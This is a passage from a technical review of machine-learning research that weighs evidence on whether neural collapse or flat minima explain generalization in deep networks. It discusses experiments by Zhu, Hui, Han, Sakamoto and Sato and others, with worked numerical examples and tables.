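Zhu and colleagues' other experiment keeps the real labels and changes only the optimizer. It therefore addresses an objection that a supporter of collapse could raise, that the claim was only ever about data with a real pattern to learn. They trained a ResNet-18 on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with SGD, with Adam, and with L-BFGS, a method that also estimates the curvature of the loss. Weight decay was 0.0005 in all the runs, and they did not augment the data with altered copies of the images.

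The measures of all four collapse properties approached zero with all three optimizers, but Zhu and colleagues report notable differences in test accuracy. They plotted accuracy curves for each optimizer and gave one pair of figures for the standard training objective, 99.60% on MNIST and 78.42% on CIFAR-10. They cautioned that they had used the default L-BFGS in a common software library and that other versions might generalize better.

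Their explanation is that a large network has infinitely many weight settings that produce the same collapsed features on the training set. These settings perform differently on new images, and each optimizer favours some of them over others. The differences in test accuracy must then come from the earlier layers, which the unconstrained features model leaves out. Zhao and colleagues found that AdamW does not reach collapse even in that model, so Zhu and colleagues' other conclusion, that collapse is independent of the algorithm, is too strong.

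This comparison is better evidence about the networks people use than the random-label experiments are, but it supports a weaker conclusion because all of its networks generalized to some extent. It shows that collapse on the training data does not determine how well a network generalizes, but leaves open whether each network would have generalized worse without collapsing.

### More collapse and worse transfer

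Hui and colleagues also argue that collapse can make features worse for reuse on other tasks. Suppose a network learns to sort the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into just two groups, six kinds of animal and four kinds of object. If its features collapse to two points, one for each group, images within each group become indistinguishable. A new classifier that uses these features can get at most one class in each group right, so its accuracy on the original ten classes can't exceed 20%.

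Hui and colleagues tested a version of this with trained networks. On MNIST, a network with three hidden layers first learned to tell odd digits from even ones, using 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 first learned to tell animals from objects, using 20,000 images from eight of the classes. The researchers saved copies at various points in training, then retrained each copy to recognize the individual classes, using 500 further digits or 10,000 further images. They tried a range of learning rates and kept the best result. On both datasets, the copies with more train collapse ended with lower accuracy on the new task.

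The more collapsed copies had also trained for longer on the first task, so something else about long training may have caused the drop in performance. The MNIST result is also imprecise, because it is based on 100 test digits. But according to Kothapalli's review, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) also found that networks trained on ImageNet transferred less well to other datasets when the training loss produced more collapse. Networks trained with squared error transferred less well than those trained with ordinary cross-entropy.

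These findings are compatible with the successful transfer to new classes that Galanti, György and Hutter reported. Their new classes came from the same pool as the training classes, whereas the new task used by Hui and colleagues depended on distinctions that the first task had rewarded the network for ignoring. Neither kind of transfer is generalization in the sense of accuracy on new examples of the same task.

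### Sufficiency fails, necessity remains open

The wrong-cluster network and the networks trained on random labels reach train collapse without generalizing, so train collapse is not sufficient for generalization. Refuting necessity would require a network that generalizes without collapse. Collapse could also still contribute to generalization when other conditions are met.

Hui and colleagues offer one realistic case against necessity. Nakkiran and colleagues (2020) trained networks for less than one epoch on very large datasets, so each network saw each example at most once. These networks could match the accuracy of networks trained repeatedly on a smaller set until they fitted it. Hui and colleagues argue that the networks trained for less than one epoch don't show train collapse, because they never fit their training set. This is plausible, but they inferred it without measuring the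 features. A network that classifies examples accurately before training on them may already cluster them to some extent, and without a threshold for collapse it is hard to say how loose the clusters must be for the network to count as a counterexample.

### Links that depend on the data

Some researchers connect collapse to generalization only under certain conditions. *Beyond Unconstrained Features* (Hong and Ling, 2024) derives one such condition for small ReLU networks, with the inputs included in the analysis. Each class has n training examples, drawn from a Gaussian centred at μ for the first class and −μ for the second, with standard deviation σ in each of d input dimensions. A neuron with weight vector β collapses the first class if ⟨β, x⟩ = 1 for every example x in that class and ⟨β, x⟩ ≤ 0 for every example in the second. ReLU then sets the non-positive values to zero.

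If d is at least 2n, such a β exists however noisy the data are, and even if the labels are random, because there are at least as many adjustable weights as conditions to satisfy. Hong and Ling then examined classifiers built from two such neurons, one for each class. When the noise is low compared with the length of μ, some collapsed classifier has an error of order 1/n² or less. When the noise is high and d is at least 2n log n, every collapsed classifier of this type has an error near 50%. They conclude that generalization depends heavily on the signal-to-noise ratio, even when collapse occurs.

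However, most of the error at high noise is unrelated to collapse. If the two clouds overlap, even the ideal classifier, which checks the sign of ⟨μ, x⟩, has an error of Φ(−‖μ‖/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares this error with Hong and Ling's lower bound for collapsed classifiers at n = 1,000 and d = 14,000, leaving out a correction that shrinks as n grows.

| Noise, σ/‖μ‖ | Error of the ideal classifier | Lower bound for collapsed classifiers |
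|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 16.8% |
| 3 | 36.9% | 37.4% |
| 10 | 46.0% | 46.3% |

The bound for collapsed classifiers is at most about one percentage point above the ideal error. The theorem thus shows that collapse can't eliminate the error that noisy data causes, but not that a classifier without collapse would do much better.

Hong and Ling's training runs suggest how collapse and accuracy could occur together without either causing the other. At the lowest noise level, SGD brought NC1 below 0.0001 in five of the six input dimensions they tried, while NC1 remained larger at high noise. Well-separated classes make it easier both to collapse the training features and to classify new examples.

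Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022) offer a different reply, based on earlier layers, in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*. They accept that collapse in the penultimate layer can't show whether a network generalizes, since it also occurs with random labels. But they argue that an indirect link between collapse and generalization remains possible, and record the first layer at which nearly every training example lies closest to the mean of its own class. In a ten-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST, with a 1% error tolerance, this was layer 5 with correct labels and layer 10 when 2% of the labels were corrupted. The penultimate layer separated the classes perfectly in both cases.

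From this, Galanti and colleagues derived a bound on test error. If a network separates its classes in fewer layers than it would need to fit partly corrupted labels, it probably makes few mistakes on new data. The bound assumes, among other things, that mistakes fall evenly across examples and classes. They estimated the bound at 10% on MNIST, where the actual error was 0.75%, and at 66% on CIFAR-10, where the actual error was about 27%. The bound is loose, but the older bounds they compared it with were all far above 100%. It depends on how early in the network the classes separate, which NC1 in the penultimate layer does not measure.

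### Partly wrong labels

Partly corrupted labels fall between real and random ones. With such labels, "generalization" can mean matching new labels that contain the same kind of errors, or matching the true labels. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses the second sense.

In *Memorization-Dilation*, Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022) corrupted between 2.5% and 40% of the training labels in two-class versions of four image datasets. They trained networks with nine hidden layers, ten times for each setting. To fit a cat image labelled "truck", a network has to move its features away from those of other cats, and this can scatter the features of similar unseen cats. Nguyen and colleagues measured memorization by how far the features of mislabelled training examples ended up from the average features of unseen examples of their true class. As long as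 memorization was not too large, the square root of NC1 on test images rose roughly linearly with it.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared ordinary cross-entropy with label smoothing, which trains the network toward slightly less than full confidence in each label. Both followed the same trend, but label smoothing led to less memorization and, in nearly every setting, better test accuracy. The way a network fits wrong labels thus affects its clusters on new data, and the researchers look for a link between collapse and generalization in those clusters.

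Two more recent studies of label noise examine memorization but not collapse. In *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025), a network trained on fixed wrong labels increasingly memorizes the noise in the mislabelled examples, until this outweighs the pattern that the examples of a class share. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) analyzes a method that changes labels at random during training. Memorization then stops growing, because no wrong label lasts long enough for the network to fit it, while the network keeps learning the shared pattern and reaches a low test error. In both studies, generalization depends on whether the network relies on the shared pattern or on features peculiar to single examples. NC1 on the training set can be close to zero in either case.

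## The case that generalization needs flat minima instead

If train collapse doesn't determine how well a network generalizes, some other property might. Han and colleagues propose flatness, meaning that small shifts in the weights hardly raise the loss. They argue that a network may need a flat solution to generalize, and that collapse is only one way to reach one. This would explain why collapse and good performance often occur together. They call flatness necessary in the paper's title but "potentially necessary" in the abstract.

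They also tracked both properties through grokking and trained networks with a penalty on collapse. But their claim about flatness depends mainly on a theory of why flat solutions should generalize and on experiments that push networks away from such solutions.

### Measuring flatness

The simplest measure of flatness is the trace of the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, each of which is the curvature along one weight, so a small trace means a flat solution.

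Dinh and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that this measure can change while the network's behaviour stays the same. For example, a network with a single ReLU neuron, a positive incoming weight w and a positive outgoing weight a outputs awx for any positive input x. If the loss is ½(awx − y)² and the only training example is x = 1, y = 1, every pair of weights with aw = 1 fits perfectly, and the trace is a² + w². The trace is 2 at a = w = 1 but 100.01 at a = 10 and w = 0.1, even though both networks give the same output for every input and so generalize equally well. Flatness in this sense can't be necessary for generalization, because rescaling the weights can make any good network sharp.

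Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, responded with a measure that multiplies the curvature in one layer by the size of that layer's weights. For the last layer, with a weight vector w_k for each class, relative flatness is

κ = Σ_j Σ_k ⟨w_j, w_k⟩ · Tr(H_jk)

where H_jk contains the second derivatives with respect to w_j and w_k. A low κ means a flat solution. In the one-neuron network, κ for the outgoing weight is a²w², which is 1 for both versions.

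With cross-entropy loss, κ takes a simple form. Let p_k be the probability that the network gives to class k for some training example, and let w̄ be the average of the class weight vectors, weighted by those probabilities. The example then contributes

κ = ‖h‖² · Σ_k p_k ‖w_k − w̄‖²

Han and colleagues compute an upper bound on this, averaged over the training examples:

B = ‖W‖² · ‖h‖² · (1 − Σ_k p_k²)

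Here ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared classifier weights. The last factor measures how evenly the network spreads probability across the classes. With ten classes, it is 0.9 if they all have the same probability, and it approaches zero as the probability of one class approaches one.

### From flat minima to new examples

The link from weights to new data comes from one line of algebra. If a matrix A shifts each feature vector from h to h + Ah, then

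W(h + Ah) = (W + WA)h

so disturbing the features has the same effect as disturbing the classifier weights. In a flat solution, the loss therefore stays low for feature vectors close to those of the training examples. If new examples land there and have the same labels as their neighbours, the network will do well on them.

Petzka and colleagues turned this into an equation:

generalization gap = representativeness error + average rise in loss near the training features

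The first term depends on how representative the features are, meaning how well small neighbourhoods around the training features approximate the whole distribution. If labels are locally constant, so that every point in a neighbourhood has the same label as the training example at its centre, the second term depends on flatness and is approximately δ²κ/(2m). Here m is the number of features and δ is the radius of the neighbourhoods relative to the length of the feature vectors.

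The theoretical case that flat minima are necessary is that when the representativeness error is near zero, the generalization gap is roughly δ²κ/(2m), so the gap can be small only if that expression is small.

However, the equation describes the gap in loss, not accuracy. The representativeness error is defined in terms of the loss on the whole distribution, so it includes every failure on new data that flatness doesn't account for. The wrong-cluster network from the previous section, which maps new examples of class B onto the training cluster of class A, can be arbitrarily flat. The theory excludes it because its features are not representative and the same feature vector belongs to both classes. Han and colleagues give a similar example and accept that a flat network can fail in this way. Like the argument that collapse helps if the feature map generalizes, this one depends heavily on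 a condition about where new examples land.

Petzka and colleagues also derived an explicit bound on the gap. The bound shrinks as n^(−2/(4+m)), where n is the number of training examples and m is the number of features. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, so doubling its training set would reduce this factor by only 0.3%. Petzka and colleagues expect real data to be much more representative than this worst case.

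Their experiments suggest that both conditions matter. On synthetic data, the correlation between relative flatness and the generalization gap weakened as they moved the classes closer together, and it vanished when labels were no longer locally constant. They also trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in different ways to obtain 110 solutions. Relative flatness correlated more strongly with the gap than the trace of the Hessian, the size of the weights and two other measures.

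In the grokking runs, Han and colleagues estimated the representativeness error from the training features. It began to improve when validation accuracy first rose, and reached zero when validation accuracy reached 100%. This fits the theory, but the network may have generalized because its features became representative, regardless of what happened to flatness.

### How collapse permits flatness

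Han and colleagues prove (Proposition 5.3) that a fully collapsed network can become arbitrarily flat if its classifier weights keep growing. They assume that all four properties of neural collapse hold exactly, so every centred class mean has the same length M, and each class weight vector is λ times the centred mean of its class, where λ is the scale of the classifier.

The proof shows that B, and therefore κ, approaches zero as λ grows. For every training example, the score of the correct class exceeds each other score by λM²K/(K−1), so the probability that the network gives to the wrong classes shrinks exponentially with λ, as does the last factor in B. ‖W‖² equals λ²KM², so it grows only with the square of λ, which is too slow to offset the exponential decay.

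Suppose there are ten classes, M = 1 and the global mean is zero. B rises from 8.7 at λ = 1 to about 38 at λ = 3, and starts to fall only once the network is fairly confident. At λ = 5 the network gives the correct class a probability of 96.6% and B is 16.5. At λ = 10 the probability is 99.99% and B is 0.27. At λ = 20, B is 0.000016. At each of these last three values of λ, the exact κ is a ninth of B, and the formula stated in the proposition is looser than B, at five to six times its size.

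Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number never changes which is highest, so the network's predictions and accuracy are the same at every λ, even though B falls by a factor of a million between λ = 5 and λ = 20. The loss does change. Suppose 10% of new examples land on a wrong cluster and the rest on the correct one.

| Scale λ | Bound B | Training loss | Test accuracy | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
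| 5 | 16.5 | 0.034 | 90% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.00013 | 90% | 1.11 |
| 20 | 0.000016 | 0.000000002 | 90% | 2.22 |

As the network becomes flatter, the generalization gap in loss quadruples because the network assigns higher confidence to its wrong predictions. These features are not representative, so the example doesn't contradict the theory. But it shows that a network can become far flatter while its accuracy stays the same and its test loss gets worse.

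Suppose that every new example lands on the correct cluster. Test accuracy is then 100% and the generalization gap is zero at every λ, including λ = 3, where B is highest. The theory also allows this, since clusters with no width need no neighbourhoods around them (δ = 0). So in this case, neither high accuracy nor a small gap requires flatness. A very low test loss does require confident predictions, and in this network greater confidence also brings flatness.

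Han and colleagues note that their measure of collapse, NCC, does not depend on λ, so a perfectly collapsed network can still be sharp. They expect further training with cross-entropy to raise λ and flatten the solution. That is reasonable without weight decay, but weight decay limits weight growth and may keep λ from rising past a moderate value.

### Training networks to be sharp

To test whether networks need flatness, Han and colleagues rewarded them for being sharp. They subtracted a multiple of B from the usual loss:

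loss = cross-entropy − c · B

The optimizer can lower this loss by classifying the training examples correctly or by raising B. Rewarding B can make the classifier weights grow without limit, so the researchers scaled every feature vector to length one and capped ‖W‖. They also softened the probabilities used to compute the uncertainty in the penalty, so that the penalty would keep affecting training as the network became confident. They checked that the scaling and the cap did not affect training when the penalty was absent.

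They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet. They also fine-tuned two small pretrained language models, TinyBERT and DistilGPT2, to sort sentences into five grades of sentiment. Training accuracy came close to 100% with or without the penalty. The table shows approximate validation accuracy and B under the penalty. The last column is the highest B that the cap and the scaled features allow, which is the cap squared times (1 − 1/K).

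| Task and network | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy with penalty | B with penalty | Highest possible B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 78% | 60% | about 2,000 | 2,250 |
| ImageNet-100, vision transformer | 42% | 38% | above 20,000 | 22,275 |
| Sentiment, TinyBERT | 44% | 38% | above 700 | 720 |
| Sentiment, DistilGPT2 | 45% | 37% | above 600 | 720 |

Accuracy dropped in all four cases, with the same pattern across three random seeds. Han and colleagues then removed the penalty partway through training, at epoch 200 for CIFAR-10 and epoch 150 for the others. Validation accuracy returned to roughly its ordinary level, and B fell to a value indistinguishable from that in ordinary runs. A network could thus fit its training set, perform poorly on new data for many epochs, and then improve, much as in grokking.

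### What else the penalty changed

The recovery is weak evidence about flatness, because Han and colleagues changed several other things when they removed the penalty. On CIFAR-10 they raised the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1, added a schedule that gradually lowered it, introduced weight decay of 0.0002 and stopped scaling the features. They made similar changes in the other three experiments. Each of these changes can improve accuracy by itself. A run with the same changes but with the penalty still on would show how much of the recovery came from removing the penalty.

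In another version of the paper, Han and colleagues describe removing the penalty from a smaller network, a ResNet-10 on CIFAR-10, at epoch 100. Validation accuracy rose sharply, then levelled off at around 67%. They compared this to restarting from a poor initialization, and suggested that carefully scheduling the learning rate might repair part of the damage. The new learning rate and weight decay may therefore have contributed much of the final improvement in the later experiments.

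The drop in accuracy while the penalty is on is better evidence, since the ordinary runs used the same optimizer. But accuracy stayed above the level of guessing. A network that classifies 60% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly, when guessing would give 10%, has generalized substantially from a sharp solution. The experiment can at most show that sharp networks generalize less well.

Han and colleagues' own variations on the CIFAR-10 experiment, each with a single random seed, weaken even that claim.

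| Penalty weight c | Cap on ‖W‖ | B | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | low | 78% |
| 0.001 | 50 | high | slightly below 78% |
| 0.01 | 20 | high, but below 2,000 | about 75% |
| 0.01 | 50 | about 2,000 | about 60% |
| 0.01 | 100 | nearly 8,000 | about 50% |

At a penalty weight of 0.001, the network fitted its training data and stayed sharp, with almost no loss of accuracy. Han and colleagues acknowledge that such a penalty can lead to sharp minima "without significantly degrading performance". A cap of 20 also left the network sharp and lowered accuracy by only three percentage points. In the last three rows, accuracy falls as B rises, as one would expect if sharpness were harmful, but in the last row the network had not yet fitted its training set. With larger caps or penalties of 0.1 and above, training failed, so a strong penalty evidently interferes with learning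 in general.

The four main experiments also have no common threshold for sharpness. Under the penalty, the vision transformer lost four points at a B above 20,000, and the ResNet lost 18 points at a B of about 2,000. These B values mostly reflect the chosen caps. In all four tasks, B was above 80% of its highest possible value, which requires large classifier weights and a lot of uncertainty about the correct class, at least as measured with softened probabilities. The penalty therefore penalizes confidence as well as flatness, and either could have affected what the earlier layers learned.

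In *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, Opazo (2026) identified another problem, which is that the penalty acts on B instead of κ. Adding the same vector to the weight vectors of all classes shifts every score for a given input by the same amount. This leaves the probabilities and κ unchanged but changes ‖W‖². For example, with two classes and weight vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), ‖W‖² is 2. Adding (3, 0) to both gives (4, 0) and (2, 0), which raises ‖W‖² to 20. B has risen tenfold, although the network makes the same predictions and is no sharper by the exact measure.

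An optimizer rewarded for a high B can exploit this. Opazo showed that each training step on the penalty enlarges the component that all the weight vectors share. This component is small in ordinary networks. In five ResNets, it raised B by 10 to 12% at the start of the measurements and by less later. But when Opazo trained with the penalty and a cap that did not cover the shared component, that component grew out of control in all five runs, starting at epoch 4. Han and colleagues' cap prevents this because it covers all of W, though some of the B they measured may still come from a component that does nothing.

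Opazo also repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment. Networks with the penalty were on average 10.6 percentage points less accurate than their counterparts without it, and they gained 11.9 points after Opazo removed the penalty and changed the optimizer settings. The suppression and recovery were real, but none of the five runs clearly showed the delay seen in grokking, because none both fitted the training set and fell ten points behind on new data. Three did only the first, and two did only the second. With versions of the penalty that ignore the shared component, only one or two runs out of five did both. Opazo concludes that these experiments do not resolve whether exact relative flatness is necessary.

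### The wider dispute over sharpness

Flatness has a long record as a predictor of generalization. Petzka and colleagues cite a large comparison by Jiang and colleagues (2020), in which flatness measures predicted generalization better than measures based on weight size, margins or the course of training. Later results were less consistent. *Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, 2026) cites a finding by Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) that the correlation between flatness and generalization depends on the model.

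Acharya and Dhakal (2026), in *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, even place the generalizing solution in a sharp region. They trained networks with two hidden layers to add numbers modulo P, using AdamW. An optimizer can settle in a region only if the curvature there is below a limit that depends on the size of its steps. Gradient descent with learning rate η, for example, is unstable where the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, exceeds 2/η. AdamW takes smaller steps when recent gradients have been large, which raises the limit.

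For P = 41, the solution that generalized had a curvature 721 times the initial limit. Acharya and Dhakal infer that the optimizer could not stay there at first. It remained for about 200,000 steps in a flatter region where the network had only memorized its training examples, until gradients had fluctuated enough to raise the limit. They suggest that arithmetic solutions are sharp because they rely on waves that must line up precisely to reinforce one another, so that small errors in the weights ruin the answer. However, the figure of 721 compares the solution's curvature with a limit set by the optimizer, not with the curvature of the memorizing solution.

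Han and colleagues reply that many of the objections of earlier critics concern classical measures, which rescaling can change. They leave open whether the objections carry over to relative flatness. Their reply deals well with the example by Dinh and colleagues. It would also apply to the later paper by Acharya and Dhakal, who used the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, because a solution can have a large eigenvalue and a low κ.

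The same reply doesn't work against *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (Harwani, 2026), which measured B as well as the largest eigenvalue. Harwani trained small transformers on addition modulo 97 and 113, with and without weight decay, and used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) in some runs. At each step, SAM looks for the point within a given radius of the current weights where the loss is highest, then updates the weights using the gradient from that point. This steers training away from solutions near which the loss rises steeply.

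None of the 180 runs that used SAM without weight decay grokked, although their solutions were the flattest. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, with or without SAM, 99% grokked. The table shows averages for addition modulo 113, with a SAM radius of 0.75.

| Training | B, one layer | Accuracy, one layer | B, two layers | Accuracy, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 48 | 31% | 12,300 | 31% |
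| SAM only | 2.7 | 45% | 0.43 | 33% |
| Weight decay only | 9.2 | 100% | 6.4 million | 88% |
| SAM and weight decay | 1,599 | 100% | 798 | 99.9% |

The runs with only SAM show that flatness is not sufficient for generalization. Han and colleagues can accept this, because a memorizing network need not have representative features. The networks in the last row are harder for them to explain, because they classify nearly all new examples correctly even though their B is hundreds of times higher than that of the networks trained with SAM alone, which did not generalize.

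The comparison also has weaknesses. B varied widely between runs with identical settings. Among the one-layer networks trained without SAM, those with weight decay had a lower B, as Han and colleagues would expect, and only the two-layer networks showed the reverse. All five of those had exceeded 99% accuracy at some point but averaged 88% at the end, so Harwani may have measured some of them during an unstable stretch. Weight decay also limits a network's confidence, and lower confidence can raise B without affecting accuracy, as it did in the collapsed network with ten classes. Harwani similarly criticizes relative flatness for changing with a network's confidence even if its predictions stay the same. If so, a high B in an accurate network is evidence against the claim that accuracy requires a low B, but it is little evidence of how flat the solution is in a sense that doesn't depend on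 confidence.

Flatness did affect the speed of grokking. With weight decay on, adding SAM made the networks generalize up to four times sooner, measured in epochs. Harwani concludes that weight decay selects the generalizing solution and that favoring flat solutions helps the network leave the memorizing one.

Han and colleagues had doubted that SAM leads to flatter minima, citing earlier work, but in Harwani's experiments SAM alone did so by every measure. Han and colleagues also note that penalizing flatness delays generalization, whereas encouraging it brings little improvement. They base the second claim on *FAM* (2023), in which some of them added relative flatness to the training objective. Their explanation is that SGD already favours flat solutions. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, calls the relationship between flatness and generalization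 "subtle" but supports this explanation, holding that the noise in small batches usually drives SGD toward flatter regions.

### Equally flat solutions, only one of which generalizes

Harwani also built a small example showing why flatness alone may fail to distinguish memorizing from generalizing. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. A memorizing network has one neuron for each training example, and each neuron responds only to its own example. A generalizing network has four neurons, one for each combination of the first two signs. In both networks, exactly one neuron responds to each training example and the output is equally sensitive to that neuron's weights, so the two networks have the same Hessian trace.

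With d = 10, 100 training examples and the simplest choice of scale, both networks have a trace of 12, but the sum of squared weights is 9,200 for the memorizing network and 16 for the generalizing one. Weight decay therefore favours the generalizing network, while a preference for a small trace favours neither.

Wen, Li and Ma (2023) used a closely related task to construct solutions that are as flat as possible and still fail on new data. Vardhan and colleagues argue that this failure depends on inputs made up of +1 and −1. They analyzed regression with two-layer networks and Gaussian inputs, where the correct output depends on only a few directions in the input. If there is little noise and the network can represent the target well, every solution whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum generalizes.

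They also identified a class of solutions that generalize poorly and that rescaling cannot make that flat. For ReLU networks, the trace of these solutions is at least about √n times the minimum, where n is the number of training examples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100 times the minimum with 10,000 examples. Solutions that are fairly flat but above the minimum are not guaranteed to generalize. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of why flat minima may fail to generalize when the input has many dimensions, in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*.

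Vardhan and colleagues prove that extreme flatness is sufficient for generalization in their setting. Their theorem doesn't show that flatness is necessary, because the rescaling described by Dinh and colleagues can turn any of these flat solutions into a sharp one with the same predictions.

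## Whether collapse comes before generalization in grokking runs

Han and colleagues based part of their case for flatness on the order of events in grokking. In their runs, the training features started to cluster while the network was still failing on new data, but relative flatness improved only when the network generalized. In Sakamoto and Sato's runs, the clusters instead tightened just as test accuracy rose. Clustering therefore seems to be part of memorization in the first study and part of generalization in the second.

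### The two sets of runs

Both groups used AdamW, but they trained different networks on different tasks and measured collapse in different ways.

| | Han and colleagues | Sakamoto and Sato |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Modular arithmetic | MNIST digits |
| Network | Two-layer transformer | Four-layer fully connected network, initial weights scaled up by 8 |
| Training data | Half of all input pairs | 1,000 images |
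| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Weight decay | 1.0 | 0.01 in the main run, varied in others |
| Length of run | 1,000,000 steps | 300,000 steps |
| Random seeds | 3 | 5 |
| Measure of collapse | NCC | RNC1 |
| When the measure falls | From memorization onwards, then sharply at generalization | As test accuracy rises |

The last row shows that the conflict is smaller than it first appears. Han and colleagues report that NCC and relative flatness both "decrease sharply when the network starts generalizing", and that NCC had already been falling before then. Only this early decline conflicts with Sakamoto and Sato's result. The decline doesn't show that the network had collapsed before it generalized, because NCC had not yet dropped sharply.

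Sakamoto and Sato looked at how far individual digits lay from the boundary between two classes. When the network had just fitted its training set, the training 0s and 1s were already separated but widely scattered. By step 100,000, each class had shrunk almost to a single point. The same happened with 4s and 5s and with 8s and 9s. Stronger weight decay made RNC1 fall and test accuracy rise sooner, and shortened the delay between fitting and generalizing. But weight decay acts on every layer, so it could make both changes happen sooner without either causing the other.

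Zhao and colleagues found that AdamW can tighten the clusters without producing full neural collapse, so a falling measure in either set of runs does not necessarily mean that the network has collapsed.

### How NCC and RNC1 differ

NCC adds up the pairwise variance ratio of Galanti and colleagues over all pairs of classes:

NCC = Σ_{c≠c′} (V_c + V_c′) / (2‖μ_c − μ_c′‖²)

Here V_c is the scatter of class c around its mean μ_c. Han and colleagues sum the squared distances from μ_c, while Galanti and colleagues average them. Summing makes NCC larger for larger training sets but doesn't affect the trend within a run.

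RNC1 leaves out the distances between classes:

RNC1 = (average of ‖h(x) − μ_c‖² over training examples) / R²

Here μ_c is the mean of the example's own class and R is the length of the longest feature vector.

In an appendix, Sakamoto and Sato use this difference to argue that the two sets of results are consistent. As a network fits its training set, it moves the class means apart, which lowers NCC even if the clusters stay the same width. They argue that RNC1 isolates the later tightening of the clusters, which they consider the cause of generalization.

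Suppose two classes each have a mean feature vector of length one. Each class has two examples, one on either side of the mean, at a distance of 0.316 and at right angles to it. The variance of each class is 0.1, and every feature vector has a squared length of 1.1. Now suppose the two clusters rotate around the origin without changing shape.

| Arrangement | Squared distance between means | Pairwise ratio used in NCC | RNC1 |
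|---|---|---|---|
| Means 60° apart | 1 | 0.1 | 0.091 |
| Means 90° apart | 2 | 0.05 | 0.091 |
| Means 180° apart | 4 | 0.025 | 0.091 |
| Means 60° apart, all features shifted by 3 in a new direction | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0099 |

As the means turn from 60 to 180 degrees apart, the pairwise ratio drops to a quarter, but RNC1 stays the same. The drop is larger if the means start closer together. At 10 degrees apart the ratio is 3.3, and separation alone could reduce it more than a hundredfold. NCC can therefore fall early even if the clusters aren't tightening.

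The last row shows that RNC1 has its own weakness. Adding the same vector to every feature doesn't change the width of the clusters or the distance between them, and the classifier can cancel the shift by adjusting its constants b_k, so the predictions stay the same. But RNC1 falls to about a ninth of its value because the longest feature vector is now longer. Experimenters would have to report the scatter, the distances between means and the feature lengths separately to find out what changed in a run.

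### Whether the measures explain the disagreement

Sakamoto and Sato's reply may be correct, but another measurement from their MNIST runs casts some doubt on it. The condition number of the matrix of class means, which is the matrix's largest singular value divided by its smallest, approached 1 at almost the same time as RNC1 fell. For two means of equal length, the condition number is 1.7 when they are 60 degrees apart and 1 when they are at right angles. Means that are all equally long and at right angles to each other form a simplex ETF once their average is subtracted.

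This suggests that the class means in the MNIST runs were still moving apart when test accuracy rose, long after the network had fitted its training set. If so, NCC would probably have dropped a lot late in training on MNIST too, and the early decline on modular arithmetic would be due at least partly to the task or the network. The inference is uncertain because, with ten classes, the condition number can be high even when most of the means are already far apart.

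Sakamoto and Sato's other experiments, most of which did not produce grokking, show how far the link between RNC1 and test accuracy extends.

| Network and data | Grokking | RNC1 and test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, FashionMNIST | Yes | RNC1 falls as accuracy rises |
| Convolutional, MNIST | No | Both improve while the network fits its training set |
| One-layer vision transformer, MNIST | No | The trends differ |
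| One-layer transformer, two text datasets (SST-2 and AG News) | No | RNC1 peaks, then falls as accuracy slowly improves |
| One-layer transformer, questions of six types (TREC-6) | No | RNC1 peaks, then falls |

The features of the convolutional network were already well clustered when it first fitted its training set. Sakamoto and Sato suggest that convolution picks out useful features early, so generalization would not be delayed. With a weight decay of 0.1, RNC1 kept falling after training accuracy reached 100%, and test accuracy improved further. These results fit their account, but the evidence from grokking itself comes from one network design, with enlarged initial weights, on two sets of small greyscale images.

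The vision transformer is the exception, because RNC1 did not track its test accuracy, while NC1, which divides by the spread of the class means, did. Sakamoto and Sato explain that RNC1 can be small early in training because the class means are still close together. This is compatible with their error bound, which depends on the position of the means as well as the variance. But this result weakens their objection to NCC, since the measure that includes separation tracked generalization better here.

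They did not test modular arithmetic, which they consider closer to regression than to classification because the answers are ordered numbers. This is a weak reason to exclude it, because Han and colleagues followed the set-up of Power and colleagues, in which the numbers are arbitrary symbols to the network. The task is unusual, though, because its class weights can settle on a circle instead of a simplex, as *Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) found for addition.

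No published experiment seems to have tracked both NCC and RNC1 through the same grokking run. The conflicting results come from studies that differ in both task and measure, so we can't tell from them which difference accounts for the disagreement.

### Class separation on modular arithmetic

The closest experiment to a direct comparison is in *ILDR* (Golwala, 2026), which trained small transformers on modular arithmetic and measured how new examples clustered by class. The measure is the average squared distance between class means divided by the average within-class variance, so a higher value means more collapse. With 97 equally weighted classes, it equals 2.02 divided by NC1. Golwala recorded a warning whenever the measure reached 2.5 times its value at step 3,000, which means NC1 on new examples had fallen to 40% of its value at that step.

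In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, the warning came an average of 950 steps (range 500 to 1,300) before test accuracy reached 95%. Golwala explains that the class means begin to separate faster than the scatter within classes grows, so the ratio improves at first even though the clusters are getting wider. Sakamoto and Sato suppose something similar for NCC. However, NCC describes training examples and Golwala measured new ones, so this result makes their reply more plausible without confirming it.

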